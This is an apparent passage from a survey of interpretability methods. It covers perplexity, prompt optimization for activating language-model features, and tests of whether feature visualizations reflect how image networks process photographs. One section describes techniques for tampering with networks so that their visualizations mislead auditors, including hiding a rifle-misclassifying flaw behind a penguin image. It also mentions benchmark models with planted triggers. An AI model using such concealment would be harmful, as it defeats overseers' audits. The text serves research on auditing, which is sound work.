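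*N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Dan Jurafsky and James Martin's textbook on language processing, illustrates perplexity with a language of three words: red, green and blue. Suppose a model always gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. In the text "red red red red blue", each "red" has a surprise of 0.22 and "blue" has a surprise of 2.30. The average is 0.64, so the perplexity is 1.89. A model that gave all three words equal probability would have a perplexity of 3 on the same text, because perplexity is in effect the number of equally likely words the model has to choose from.

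Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. On one set of Wall Street Journal articles, a model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962, while one that also used the two preceding words scored 109. Jurafsky and Martin add that two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

The toy language also shows that the text with the lowest perplexity need not be the most natural. Text that only repeats "red" has the lowest possible perplexity, 1.25, but a typical text has green or blue for about a fifth of its words and a perplexity of about 1.89. The model would produce fifty reds in a row only about once in 70,000 attempts.

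### Searching for activation and fluency together

GCG, the token-swapping search, usually returns gibberish because nothing in its objective favours readable text. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson and colleagues published in January 2024, was the first successful method for finding fluent prompts that activate a language model's internal features. It gives a prompt t the score

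L(t) = f(t) − λH(t),

where f(t) is the target's activation, H(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy and λ is a weight that sets how much fluency matters. The best weight varies from target to target and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO uses several at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight, spaced from 0.1 to 10, and ran the search as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
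2. Make 32 variants of each prompt by single-token swaps, as in GCG, with a shortlist of 512 tokens for every position.
3. Compute the activation and cross-entropy of all 256 variants. For each of the eight weights, keep the variant with the highest score. One variant may win at several weights.
4. Return to step 2 with the winners, for 300 rounds in all.
5. Every 30 rounds, restart the search. Draw a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the prompt that scores best at that weight, and rebuild the population from its variants.

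The search restarts because it often gets stuck at prompts that no single swap can improve. A restart makes the results worse at first, but after about ten rounds they are typically better than before at every level of fluency. GCG is the special case with one prompt and a weight of zero.

The weight on cross-entropy can change which of two prompts scores higher. For one neuron in layer 27, "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" produces an activation of 2.27 and has a cross-entropy of 3.37, while "naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" produces an activation of 4.52 and has a cross-entropy of 7.09. The score is the activation minus the weighted cross-entropy, so the second prompt scores higher at a weight of 0.1 (3.81 to 1.93) and the first scores higher at a weight of 1 (−1.10 to −2.57).

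A run therefore produces a frontier, the set of prompts for which the search found no alternative that was both more fluent and more activating, and the researcher can choose among them. To decide what counts as fluent, Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of 12-token stretches of the Pile, a large collection of text, under Pythia-12B, which they used both as the target network and to measure fluency. The mean was 3.7 and the standard deviation was 1.1. They treated prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the mean, as within the range of natural text. A cross-entropy of 6 is a perplexity of about 400, compared with about 40 at the mean.

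### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues closely studied L10.N5, the neuron in layer 10 that responds to "for example". Optimized prompts with a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average for natural text, activated it 1 to 1.5 units more than real text did, but not every run produced such prompts. The highest activation each of sixty runs reached with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6.

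The prompts below come from those runs. Each is 12 tokens long, and the table gives only the words at the end.

| End of the prompt | What comes before | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | A fairly plain instruction | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| "(ie example, if" | A phrase about prices | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| "Exsample" | The names of form fields | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| "(For exampl," | A broken instruction | 6.85 | 8.06 |
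| "for EX'd example" | A jumble | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| "(so for example" | A jumble | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| "(* ejemplo" | A jumble of medical words | 9.66 | 7.64 |

All of these prompts contain something a person would recognize as a reference to an example, including the Spanish word for "example". The table does not isolate the extra effect of combining phrases, as in "ie for example", because the rest of the prompt also changes.

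Cross-entropy is a poor measure of how natural these prompts are. "(ie example, if" combines two triggers in a way hardly anyone would write, yet its score is almost exactly the average for natural text. "Ejemplo" is an ordinary word, but its prompt has the worst score in the table. Prompts containing "so for example" score near both ends of the range because the score averages over all 12 tokens and mostly reflects the text around the trigger.

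The surrounding text also matters: the same three words have an effect on the neuron that is 2.8 units larger after a jumble than after a plain instruction. The jumble includes "percent" and "number", which may be genuine cues that an example is coming, or its tokens may be adding interference, and we can't tell which from how improbable the tokens are.

These prompts may also be atypical, even when they are fluent. Many unrelated texts activate L10.N5 up to about 5, and its triggers are nearly all related to examples only above that level. Someone who looked only at the most activating prompts would get a clear account of the neuron but miss much of its ordinary activity.

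### Later searches on SAE latents

Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, applied EPO to SAE latents in two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B. The optimized prompts mostly matched what the top-activating natural examples suggested. For one GPT-2 latent about legalization, the first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more strongly than anything in about three million tokens of text.

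ContextBench, by Graham and colleagues, made such tests more systematic. It contains 205 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different words trigger them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. It also includes story-editing tasks and models with planted triggers. For each method, Graham and colleagues report the strongest result among texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, a range they chose to match human writing.

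They also developed two variants of EPO to deal with its tendency to get stuck. EPO changes only one token at a time, but making a prompt more fluent may require changing several together. If an important word consists of two tokens, for instance, replacing either one alone may leave nonsense.

- EPO-Assist sends the current prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, every 50 rounds. GPT-4o looks for a pattern in the most activating ones and writes new, more natural sentences, which join the population.
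- EPO-Inpainting works every 15 rounds. It fixes the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation, plus a random quarter of the rest. A second language model, LLaDA, then fills the gaps using the words on both sides.

The paper gives detailed results for 102 Gemma latents. EPO and both variants each activated about 95 to 97 per cent of these latents more strongly than the top natural examples did. On average, EPO's prompts reached 3.1 times the highest activation recorded from the corpus, and EPO-Inpainting's reached 3.8 times. GPT-4o alone, given the natural examples and a description of the latent, beat the natural examples on only 17 per cent of latents. The natural examples were the best in a database, and better ones may exist elsewhere in human writing.

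Some optimized prompts corrected earlier interpretations of latents. The natural examples for one latent suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but naming famous people from the past activated it more. Another latent had a misleading published description and responded mostly to the number "1".

Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether fluency helps at all. Their method, ADAPT (February 2026), starts with a beam search, which grows many prompts one token at a time and keeps the most activating at each step. The search runs in three separate groups so that they don't all converge on versions of the same prompt. ADAPT then improves the prompts over 25 rounds, each time choosing at random between GCG's gradient-guided swaps and replacements drawn from the model's own predictions. Every group keeps its two best prompts, and the remaining places go to the prompts that have improved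 most. ADAPT increases its fluency penalty gradually, so the penalty has little influence on the early search.

Cardoso and colleagues tested 486 latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70 per cent of them, than EPO on 79 per cent, and than BEAST, a beam search without gradients, on 84 per cent. GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of latents, whereas in ContextBench EPO had beaten GCG on 92 per cent. Much of this difference arises because ContextBench discarded most of GCG's prompts as insufficiently fluent, while Cardoso and colleagues compared only activations. They also let GCG improve six prompts independently, whereas EPO's six competed within one population.

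When Cardoso and colleagues added a cross-entropy penalty to GCG, heavier penalties produced weaker activations. They then had three raters, one of them a co-author, judge prompts for 60 latents. The raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top natural examples, then scored each prompt from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matched the examples). A moderate cross-entropy penalty did not significantly change the scores. ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than GCG's with or without the penalty.

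Among the plain GCG prompts, activation and the raters' marks had a correlation of 0.645. Cardoso and colleagues take this as evidence that optimizing for activation recovers meaningful patterns. It is better evidence than fluency, because the raters were looking for the natural trigger and not just for good English. But the researchers had added ten of the 60 latents because a search had activated them strongly, which could have raised the correlation. The relation was also less clear among weaker prompts. Even when a trigger is visible, it may not account for the whole activation. In the worked example on interference, the mixture contained the real trigger, but the trigger supplied only half of the reading.

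### What follows from a good score

Graham and colleagues expect fluent prompts to be more likely to occur in use, harder to detect and more revealing about the underlying mechanism. The definition of cross-entropy supports the first expectation. If two 12-token prompts have cross-entropies of 4 and 8 nats per token, their total cross-entropies differ by 48 nats, so the model considers the first prompt about 7 × 10²⁰ times as probable as the second. If the model's predictions resemble what its users will write, a developer should worry much more about the first prompt.

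The expectation about mechanism needs further support, because perplexity depends only on the model's next-token predictions. Two prompts with the same perplexity can activate the target through different upstream components. In the invented unit T, a readable paragraph that touched on enough unrelated subjects could reach the threshold through the weak detectors alone. A plain "for example" among random tokens would have high perplexity but still activate T by the normal route. Thompson and colleagues also treated perplexity and mechanism as separate. They hoped for an extension of EPO to find "mechanistic diversity", meaning prompts that activate the same feature through different upstream circuitry.

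Requiring fluency may still rule out some shortcuts, since it leaves the search fewer ways to combine unrelated features. In one experiment that fits this idea, Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers of Pythia-12B and looked for prompts whose activations pointed along them. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO beat the best prompts from 100 million tokens of the Pile, but with a limit of 6 it did about as well or slightly worse. So its advantage on these directions came from improbable prompts. Those prompts may exploit interference, or they may combine ordinary triggers in ways that nobody writes.

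Fluent text can also reach a target in a way the experimenter did not intend. In one of ContextBench's stories, EPO changed the prediction for a newly secured house from "secure" to "vulnerable" by adding "however" after a sentence about locks and an alarm. In the healthcare story, the sentence about shingles that made "rash" likely was nonsense, but a fluent version such as "He had missed a week's work with shingles and a fever" would probably have a low perplexity and prime the same medical meaning.

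The output "rash" has two sets of natural causes, one for hasty decisions and one for skin complaints. The search may well have used components that ordinary medical text uses, so this needn't be a shortcut that bypasses every natural route. But it shows nothing about what makes the model consider a policy reckless, which the task was meant to investigate. Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand and found that EPO had used a second meaning in this way once and had simply inserted the target word in eight cases, compared with two for EPO-Assist.

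Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, found similar tricks when they used EPO to make models less sycophantic, or less inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. They optimized eight-token prompts to push the model's activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy. Some of the prompts contained a stray "b", which made the model more likely to answer B through its ordinary tendency to copy from the context. Because the sycophantic answer in their test questions was often labeled "(A)", this can improve the sycophancy score without changing how the model treats the user's opinion.

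Another of their prompts for reducing sycophancy, found for Llama 3.1, was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". This is readable English, but it has no evident connection to honesty or agreement, and readers would learn little from it about why the model had become less sycophantic. The strongest prompts were often incoherent, and Saini and colleagues use fluency purely to measure closeness to the model's training data, not readability.

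### Where perplexity misjudges text

Graham and colleagues tested cross-entropy against human judgement. Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts from the story task, 20 from each of four methods, on a scale from 0 to 5. The ranking by average rating had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by cross-entropy. The texts ranged from completely incoherent to perfectly natural, so much of that agreement may come from separating gibberish from good prose. The correlation is weaker evidence that cross-entropy can rank texts of similar fluency, or kinds of text that the sample may have lacked.

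Repetition is the best-known exception. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, took 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles and repeated the last ten tokens of each passage twelve times. The passages' average perplexity under GPT-2 fell from 412 to 4.8. A model can soon predict the repeated phrase from the context, so it assigns each further repetition a high probability. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reports that when researchers altered a model's activations during generation, highly repetitive answers had low perplexity even when they were incoherent.

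Repeating a trigger in an optimized prompt can raise the activation and lower the perplexity at the same time. Shabalin and colleagues found that some of the strongest prompts for a latent that responds to "quite" were little more than that word repeated. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make Pythia predict "dog", they had to ban the word from the prompt because the search often just repeated it otherwise. ContextBench's lower limit of 3 is meant to exclude such cases. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on text generation, instead reports perplexity alongside the variety of words and the share of repeated four-word sequences.

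A lower limit on perplexity can also reject good prose, which can be very predictable. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), human writing had a perplexity of 23.7 under GPT-2, while rewrites by the language model Mistral-7B had a perplexity of 9.0. ContextBench's range seems to have had this effect. It included 90 per cent of EPO's prompts for the Gemma latents, but only 79 per cent of the passages from real text and 43 per cent of GPT-4o's sentences. Since GPT-4o writes fluently, most of its rejected sentences were probably too predictable. The upper limit is high, since a cross-entropy of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100.

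Misspellings have the opposite problem, because they occur in natural text but can have high perplexity. People often write "exmaple", and a neuron that responds to it is responding to natural text. But a typing error usually breaks a familiar token into several unlikely ones. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), "development" is one token, while "develpoment" becomes four: "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Each piece can add surprise, so a strict limit on perplexity may remove the rare natural triggers that make a search worthwhile. "Exsample" passed in Thompson and colleagues' runs because the rest of its prompt was predictable enough to compensate.

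Length and punctuation also affect perplexity. Wang and colleagues cite two sentences about Nero that have perplexities of 77 and 188 separately but 61 together, because the second is easier to predict after the first. Removing the final punctuation mark from each Wikipedia passage raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. EPO's prompts usually stop mid-sentence, so researchers should compare them with equally short fragments of natural text, as Thompson and colleagues did. Their limit of 6 applies to 12-token prompts under Pythia-12B and has no particular meaning for other lengths or models.

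A very low perplexity does not guarantee that the model is processing a text correctly. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved this for transformers that meet certain mathematical conditions. If such a model predicts some sequence confidently and correctly, it must predict another sequence wrongly even though that sequence has very low perplexity.

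### When the search has already used the score

Low perplexity is weaker evidence that a text is natural when the search optimized for it. Jurafsky and Martin similarly warn that developers who test many versions of a model on the same test set gradually adapt the model to it, even if they never train on it. An EPO run may compute the cross-entropy of nearly 77,000 candidates and keep those that score well. Some will score well because of a peculiarity of the scoring model.

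Shabalin and colleagues found that Gemma gave high probability to odd fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu" at the very start of a text. The fluency penalty favoured prompts that began with these fragments, so they came to dominate the first position. The researchers got around this by putting the model's usual chat opening before each prompt. They also point out that maximizing fluency is different from sampling text in proportion to its probability. EPO searches for peaks in probability, like the endless reds in the toy language, and most natural text isn't at those peaks.

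Scoring the finished prompts with a model that took no part in the search would reveal peculiarities like Gemma's. It would not reveal weaknesses that both models share, such as assigning lower perplexity to repetitive text, which most language models do. Human ratings are therefore more independent, and those in ContextBench and ADAPT came after the search. But the raters also saw only the text, so researchers would still have to look inside the network to find out whether a fluent prompt activates the target in the usual way.

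## Comparing synthetic and natural images layer by layer

Researchers who work on images have run feature visualizations and photographs through the same network and compared the activations in every layer. In the best-known comparison, Geirhos and colleagues first built networks in which photographs and visualizations are certain to take different routes. They then measured how similar the activations for the two kinds of image are in an unmodified network.

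### A circuit with two routes

The first section described a rewired network in which unit A responds to feathers in photographs although its visualization shows a donut. The circuit behind this has six units. D is the network's own donut unit and F is its own feather unit. E is an added classifier that reads the image directly and outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a visualization. The remaining units compute

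B = ReLU(D − kE),

C = ReLU(F + kE − k),

A = B + C,

where k is a constant at least as large as D or F ever gets.

Suppose k is 100 and an image gives D = 3 and F = 8. If the image is a photograph, E is 1, so B = ReLU(3 − 100) = 0 and C = ReLU(8 + 100 − 100) = 8. A is 8, the same as the feather unit. If the image is a visualization, E is 0, so B = 3 and C = ReLU(8 − 100) = 0. A is 3, the same as the donut unit. A ReLU whose input is far below zero passes no gradient back, so while E is 0, the gradient of A reaches the pixels only through D, and each step of the search makes the image more like a donut.

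This works only if E, the classifier, also recognizes unfinished visualizations, because the search starts from noise. Geirhos and colleagues ran the standard visualization method 35 times on each of the network's 1,000 output units and saved 15 snapshots from each run. They trained the classifier on most of these snapshots and about 1.28 million photographs, and it correctly classified 99.49 per cent of images it had not seen. When they built the circuit into every output unit of Inception-V1, the classifier's rare mistakes caused the small loss of accuracy mentioned in the first section.

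They could also make the visualization show any picture they chose. When they replaced the donut unit with a filter whose weights were a copy of the Mona Lisa, the visualization of A showed the Mona Lisa. They proved that anyone can build such a circuit for any pair of units, provided that the search never passes through an image that could also be a natural one.

### Silent units and other manipulations

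The same team's other manipulation needs no classifier, because it exploits the fact that visualizations usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. They took a layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, and added to each unit's output y the output of an extra unit:

y′ = y + ReLU(g(x) + b).

The filter g mixes the original unit's pattern with a strong unrelated one, and b is a negative bias. If g's output never exceeds 10 on a photograph, a bias of −10 keeps the extra unit at zero on all photographs, so the researchers call it a silent unit. A search that maximizes y′ soon pushes g's output above 10. The extra unit then switches on, and its unrelated pattern dominates the image.

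With this method, Geirhos and colleagues gave all 512 units in the layer nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy. The method still worked when the search started from a photograph. It was a little harder to apply to an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because some photographs activated units more than the visualizations did. The researchers therefore had to let the extra units switch on for the top 1 per cent of natural activations, and accuracy fell from 63.92 to 63.78 per cent.

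Silent units are a better guide than the fooling circuit to how visualizations might go wrong by accident. The fooling circuit relies on a detector for visualizations, and there is no reason to expect one in an ordinary network. But training does not constrain how a unit behaves above the range that training images reach, so connections that have no effect on photographs could still shape a visualization. Interference between overlapping features would be one source of such connections.

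Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, later changed visualizations without adding parts to the network, by retraining its existing weights. In ResNet-50, they made the visualization of the "wolf spider" output resemble a Dalmatian, and accuracy fell from 76.1 to 75.1 per cent. They also trained a weapon detector that wrongly classed assault rifles as harmless, and made the visualization of its rifle feature show a penguin. An auditor who relied on visualizations would have missed the flaw, but the photographs that most strongly activated the feature still showed rifles.

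Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, found that this check can fail too. They changed a network's visualizations and its most activating photographs together, while reducing accuracy by less than 1 per cent. Circuits were partly robust to this attack, so they designed another that altered how circuits appear to work. All these results depend on somebody tampering with the network, so they matter most to outside auditors.

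### The layer test

Geirhos and colleagues used an unmodified Inception-V1 to test whether ordinary networks process visualizations differently from natural images. They visualized output units because they knew which natural images should activate them, such as cat photographs for the "cat" unit. They reasoned that if a visualization activates this unit in the same way as cat photographs do, it should also activate many of the same units in earlier layers, such as paw detectors.

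They compared pairs of images with Spearman's rank correlation. For each image, this method ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest, then correlates the two sets of ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For each layer they computed three averages:

- r_same, between photographs of the same class;
- r_diff, between photographs of different classes;
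- r_vis, between photographs of a class and visualizations of that class.

They then rescaled the result for visualizations so that r_diff becomes 0 and r_same becomes 1:

S = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff).

The rescaling is necessary because any two photographs have something in common, and how much varies from layer to layer. The correlations in this table are invented.

| Layer | r_same | r_diff | r_vis | S |
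|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.1 |
| Late | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.8 |

In the middle layer, a cat visualization is barely more similar to a cat photograph than an airplane photograph is. In the late layer, its similarity to a cat photograph is most of the way from the airplane photograph's level to that of another cat photograph. A weakness of the scaling is that a small change in r_vis can change S a lot when the two baselines are close together, as they are in the early layer. Raising r_vis by 0.01 there would raise S from 0 to 0.5, but in the late layer it would add only 0.02. The researchers left out a few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, and smoothed the curve across neighbouring layers.

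The comparison covered ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualizations each, and excluded photographs that the network misclassified. It still had to use a sample of the pairs, because comparing every pair of photographs in all 138 layers and sublayers would have taken about 1,800 years.

S stayed close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network, where cat photographs were about as similar to cat visualizations as to photographs of flowers or pizza. It rose in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation showed the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted a difference in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours, but they considered it a failure that the difference continued into layers that respond to object parts. They concluded that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

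### Why the score might be low or high

The rise in the last third is weak evidence of a shared route. The "cat" output is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so an image can't raise that output much without raising the activations that have large positive weights. Any successful search will therefore produce some similarity near the end, whatever path the signal took. The researchers warn that a higher correlation in later layers does not mean the activations came from the same paths.

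Low scores can also have causes other than a difference in mechanism, such as the background. Units that don't influence the target can lower the similarity, as in the example of the invented unit T. A sofa or a lawn behind the cat activates many such units, while a visualization that shows only fur and eyes does not.

Another explanation is the position of features in the image. The largest layer compared has 802,816 activations, one for each of 64 filters at each of 112 × 112 positions. The correlation matches each activation with the one from the same filter at the same position, so a cat's eye in the top left corner counts as different from one in the middle, even though the same filter responds to both. Visualizations often repeat a motif across the whole picture, while a photograph usually has a single main object. Comparing each filter's average over all positions would remove this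 effect, but not the effect of the background.

Neither explanation easily accounts for a score as low as 0 in the middle layers. If a cat visualization strongly activated the usual detectors for paws and ears, it should resemble cat photographs at least slightly more than pizza photographs do. But those detectors may be such a small part of the layer that their contribution is hard to see. The result should lower our confidence that visualizations activate the same components as natural images, but it doesn't show which ones they activate instead.

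After a reviewer asked whether visualizations fail simply because they are unlike the training data, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects outside those classes. In both sets, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than visualizations were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. The researchers concluded that a simple shift in the data was not enough to explain the result.

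However, this control compares unfamiliar photographs with each other, whereas the main test compares visualizations with familiar photographs. Two unfamiliar images can resemble each other, and the photographs in NINCO also have ordinary backgrounds, lighting and textures. A better control would compare photographs of cats with drawings of cats that the network classifies correctly. If the drawings also scored near 0, the test would be measuring the style of an image as much as its route through the network.

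The test also used only one visualization method on the output units of one network, and the researchers acknowledge that other networks may behave differently. More recent evidence from larger networks is less direct. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started with a blank white image and randomly changed one colour value of one pixel at a time, keeping a change only if it moved the network's output closer to a chosen target. They tested OpenCLIP, which represents images and captions in a common space, and DINOv3, which learns from images alone.

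After 50,000 attempted changes, the images still looked like white paper with a few coloured dots, because the search had altered less than 1 per cent of the values. For OpenCLIP, 94.1 per cent of the images matched their intended caption better than any of 999 others. The average similarity to the caption was 0.33, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of the object. For DINOv3, which compared the images with averages of real photographs, the success rate was 85.8 per cent.

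Gupta and colleagues then blended each dotted image with a photograph of the same target. Similarity to the target often fell sharply in the middle of the blend and recovered near the photograph. They infer that the two images reach the target by distinct routes "in pixel space", but they did not trace the activations inside the network, so the result does not show whether the routes also differ there. Blending two ordinary photographs of a spaniel might also produce a confusing double exposure with a low score, and none of the three kinds of blend they describe tests this. The dotted images themselves are stronger evidence. They contain no visible ears, fur or eyes, so a component that needs a recognizable ear is unlikely to be responding normally, though the images may still contain fragile patterns that real photographs share.

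### What a maximum leaves undetermined

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better method of visualization could solve the problem. They treated a unit as a function f that takes an image and returns an activation. A perfect visualization would supply the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with the two activation values. They asked how well somebody with only this information could predict f on other images.

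Their main theorem is that, without strong assumptions about f, predictions based on the visualization aren't guaranteed to be better than always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations. For any unit and any prediction method, another possible unit has the same visualization, but the prediction for it is wrong by at least half the activation range on some image.

A simple case makes this concrete. Let x be the brightness of a one-pixel image, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

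- The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5, then rises steadily to 1 at x = 1.
- The second rises steadily from 0 to 1 by x = 0.5, then stays at 1.

A visualization can show the same thing for both units, with the lowest activation at x = 0 and the highest at x = 1. But at a brightness of x = 0.5, the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. Any single prediction for both units must therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. From the visualization alone, no one could even predict whether the activation at x = 0.5 is closer to the lowest or the highest value.

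The theorem holds for neural networks in general and for functions that only rise or only fall. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the guaranteed error is at least a quarter of the range. A visualization fully determines the function only in very simple cases, such as a straight line with a single input. Knowing a sufficiently small limit on how fast the activation can change also helps.

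This result describes the worst case, not how often trained networks behave so badly. Geirhos and colleagues note that their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they leave the typical case as an open problem. They also found what they consider very preliminary evidence that real units vary. For 84 units in Inception-V1, they measured how sharply the gradient turned during the first steps of a search. Units with smaller turns were easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36, but the link weakened when they included all 512 steps.

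The theorem also applies to photographs, since those that activate a unit most are maxima too, and two units can respond the same way to all of them but differently to the rest. Photographs take the natural route by definition, so the theorem gives no reason to think that visualizations take a different one. It implies that even when an optimized input works in the normal way, we may learn little from it about how a unit responds to ordinary images that activate it moderately.

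### How well people predict activations

Visualizations help people predict activations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, using filters in the intermediate layers of Inception-V1. In each trial, a participant saw reference images that activated a filter most and least, then had to choose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. One photograph was among the most activating in the dataset and the other among the least.

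Ten people took part in the main experiment. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic reference images and 92 per cent with natural ones, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With synthetic images they were less confident and took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer correctly. Another experiment, with 23 people, also found that people did better with natural images, and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants saw only a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy fell to 65 per cent for synthetic images and 73 per cent for natural ones.

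Geirhos and colleagues report that a 2021 follow-up by Roland Zimmermann and others again found natural images more useful. It found no evidence that visualizations gave people a better causal understanding of a unit than simple alternatives did.

The score of 82 per cent is strong evidence that visualizations are related to natural triggers. People could match a synthetic pattern to a photograph only because the two had something visible in common. But Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by using photographs from the two extremes of activation. Their result doesn't show that people could have ranked photographs with moderate activations, the range that the theorem constrains least.

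The advantage of natural images also doesn't show that the network processes synthetic images along a different path. The new photographs came from the same dataset as the natural reference images, so participants could compare photographs with photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that different processing paths may explain the gap, but they measured those paths for output units, while the participants judged filters in intermediate layers. A visualization could also activate exactly the same components as a natural image and still be hard to interpret because it repeats a pattern many times in garish colours.

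### VITAL and the distribution of activations

If visualizations fail because they produce unnatural activations, an obvious remedy is to make natural activations part of the goal. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, did this by giving up maximization altogether. Their method searches for an image whose activations are distributed like those of real photographs:

1. Choose reference images. For an output unit, these are 50 random training photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they are the 50 patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.
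2. Run the references through the network. In several layers, take each channel, sort its values at all positions from lowest to highest, and average the sorted lists across the references.
3. Run the current synthetic image through the network and rank the values in each of its channels.
4. Give each position a goal. The position with the lowest value should have the lowest value in the averaged list, the next should have the second lowest, and so on.
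5. Compute the average squared distance from these goals, follow its gradient back to the pixels, adjust the image, and return to step 3.

Suppose a channel has four positions. Two reference photographs have the sorted values (0, 0, 1, 7) and (0, 0, 3, 5), which average to (0, 0, 2, 6). If the synthetic image currently has the values (4, 1, 5, 3), its targets are (2, 0, 6, 0). The third position has the highest value, so its target is 6. The first has the next highest, so its target is 2, and the other two have targets of 0. The average squared distance is (4 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3.75. The search therefore strengthens the main occurrence of the pattern and weakens the others, which discourages the repetition typical of ordinary visualizations.

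Matching activations can also add irrelevant features when the target is a unit inside the network. A detector for birds' beaks may respond most to photographs that also contain grass, and matching the activations those photographs produce would put grass in the synthetic image. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the target before they match the distributions. They compute relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the target and divides its activation among the units that fed it, layer by layer back towards the image. Grass detectors that do not feed the beak detector get a relevance near zero, so activating them does little to improve the match.

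The gains in recognizability were large. Görgün and colleagues gave the images to CLIP, a separate model that matches images with captions, and recorded how often it picked the correct class from ImageNet's 1,000. The Fourier method in the table is essentially the standard one Olah and colleagues published in 2017. MACO is a newer version that copies the strength of each spatial frequency from natural images. DeepInversion also uses statistics of the network's features, but it cannot visualize units inside a network, and the researchers did not report its results for every network.

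| Network | Photographs | VITAL | DeepInversion | MACO | Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.1% | 66.6% | 29.9% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 65.7% | 63.5% | – | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| DenseNet121 | 70.6% | 58.7% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 4.9% |
| ViT-L-16 | 64.8% | 68.2% | – | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| ViT-L-32 | 65.8% | 56.0% | – | 17.5% | 10.3% |

Human judgments were consistent with the CLIP results. In a study with 58 participants, VITAL's images received much higher ratings than those of other methods, and participants' descriptions of them were closer to the true class. In a test based on the 2021 follow-up study, another 42 people predicted how changes to an image, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. For units inside ResNet50, they were right 95.2 per cent of the time with VITAL, 88.9 per cent with MACO and 87.3 per cent with the Fourier method. The study compared only synthetic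 images, so it does not overturn the finding that photographs are more helpful.

Görgün and colleagues also compared synthetic images for 90 inner units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A VITAL image activated the unit more than such a photograph about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for MACO and 31 per cent for the Fourier method. MACO and the Fourier method, which are designed to maximize activation, therefore did so less well than VITAL, which only imitates photographs. In the ResNet-50 layer that Geirhos's team studied, however, visualizations activated units far more than photographs did, so the gap may depend on the units and on how the search is set up.

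### Testing an image that already imitates photographs

None of these gains shows that the network processes VITAL's images the way it processes natural ones, and Görgün and colleagues did not run the layer test. The closest they came was mapping the activations in ResNet50's second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. Photographs formed a cluster for each breed. VITAL's images fell in the middle of the right clusters, while images from the Fourier method gathered at one point far from all of them.

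VITAL would probably score well on the layer test, but a high score would be weak evidence that its images engage the same mechanisms as photographs. The score depends on which channels in a layer are strongly active, and VITAL copies the distribution of values in each channel from photographs of the class. If the photographs strongly activate a channel for fur, the search makes that channel strongly active in the synthetic image too. The correlation with photographs would then rise whether or not the fur channel helps to produce the output. A high score would be more informative for ordinary visualizations, because they are not optimized to match photographs in those layers. A low score for VITAL would still be informative, since it would mean that its images failed to match photographs despite being optimized to do so.

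*Feature Accentuation* shows how this can play out. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) introduces a method that starts from a photograph x₀ and changes it to increase the target's activation, while penalizing any departure from the photograph's own activations in a chosen layer:

maximize f(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖,

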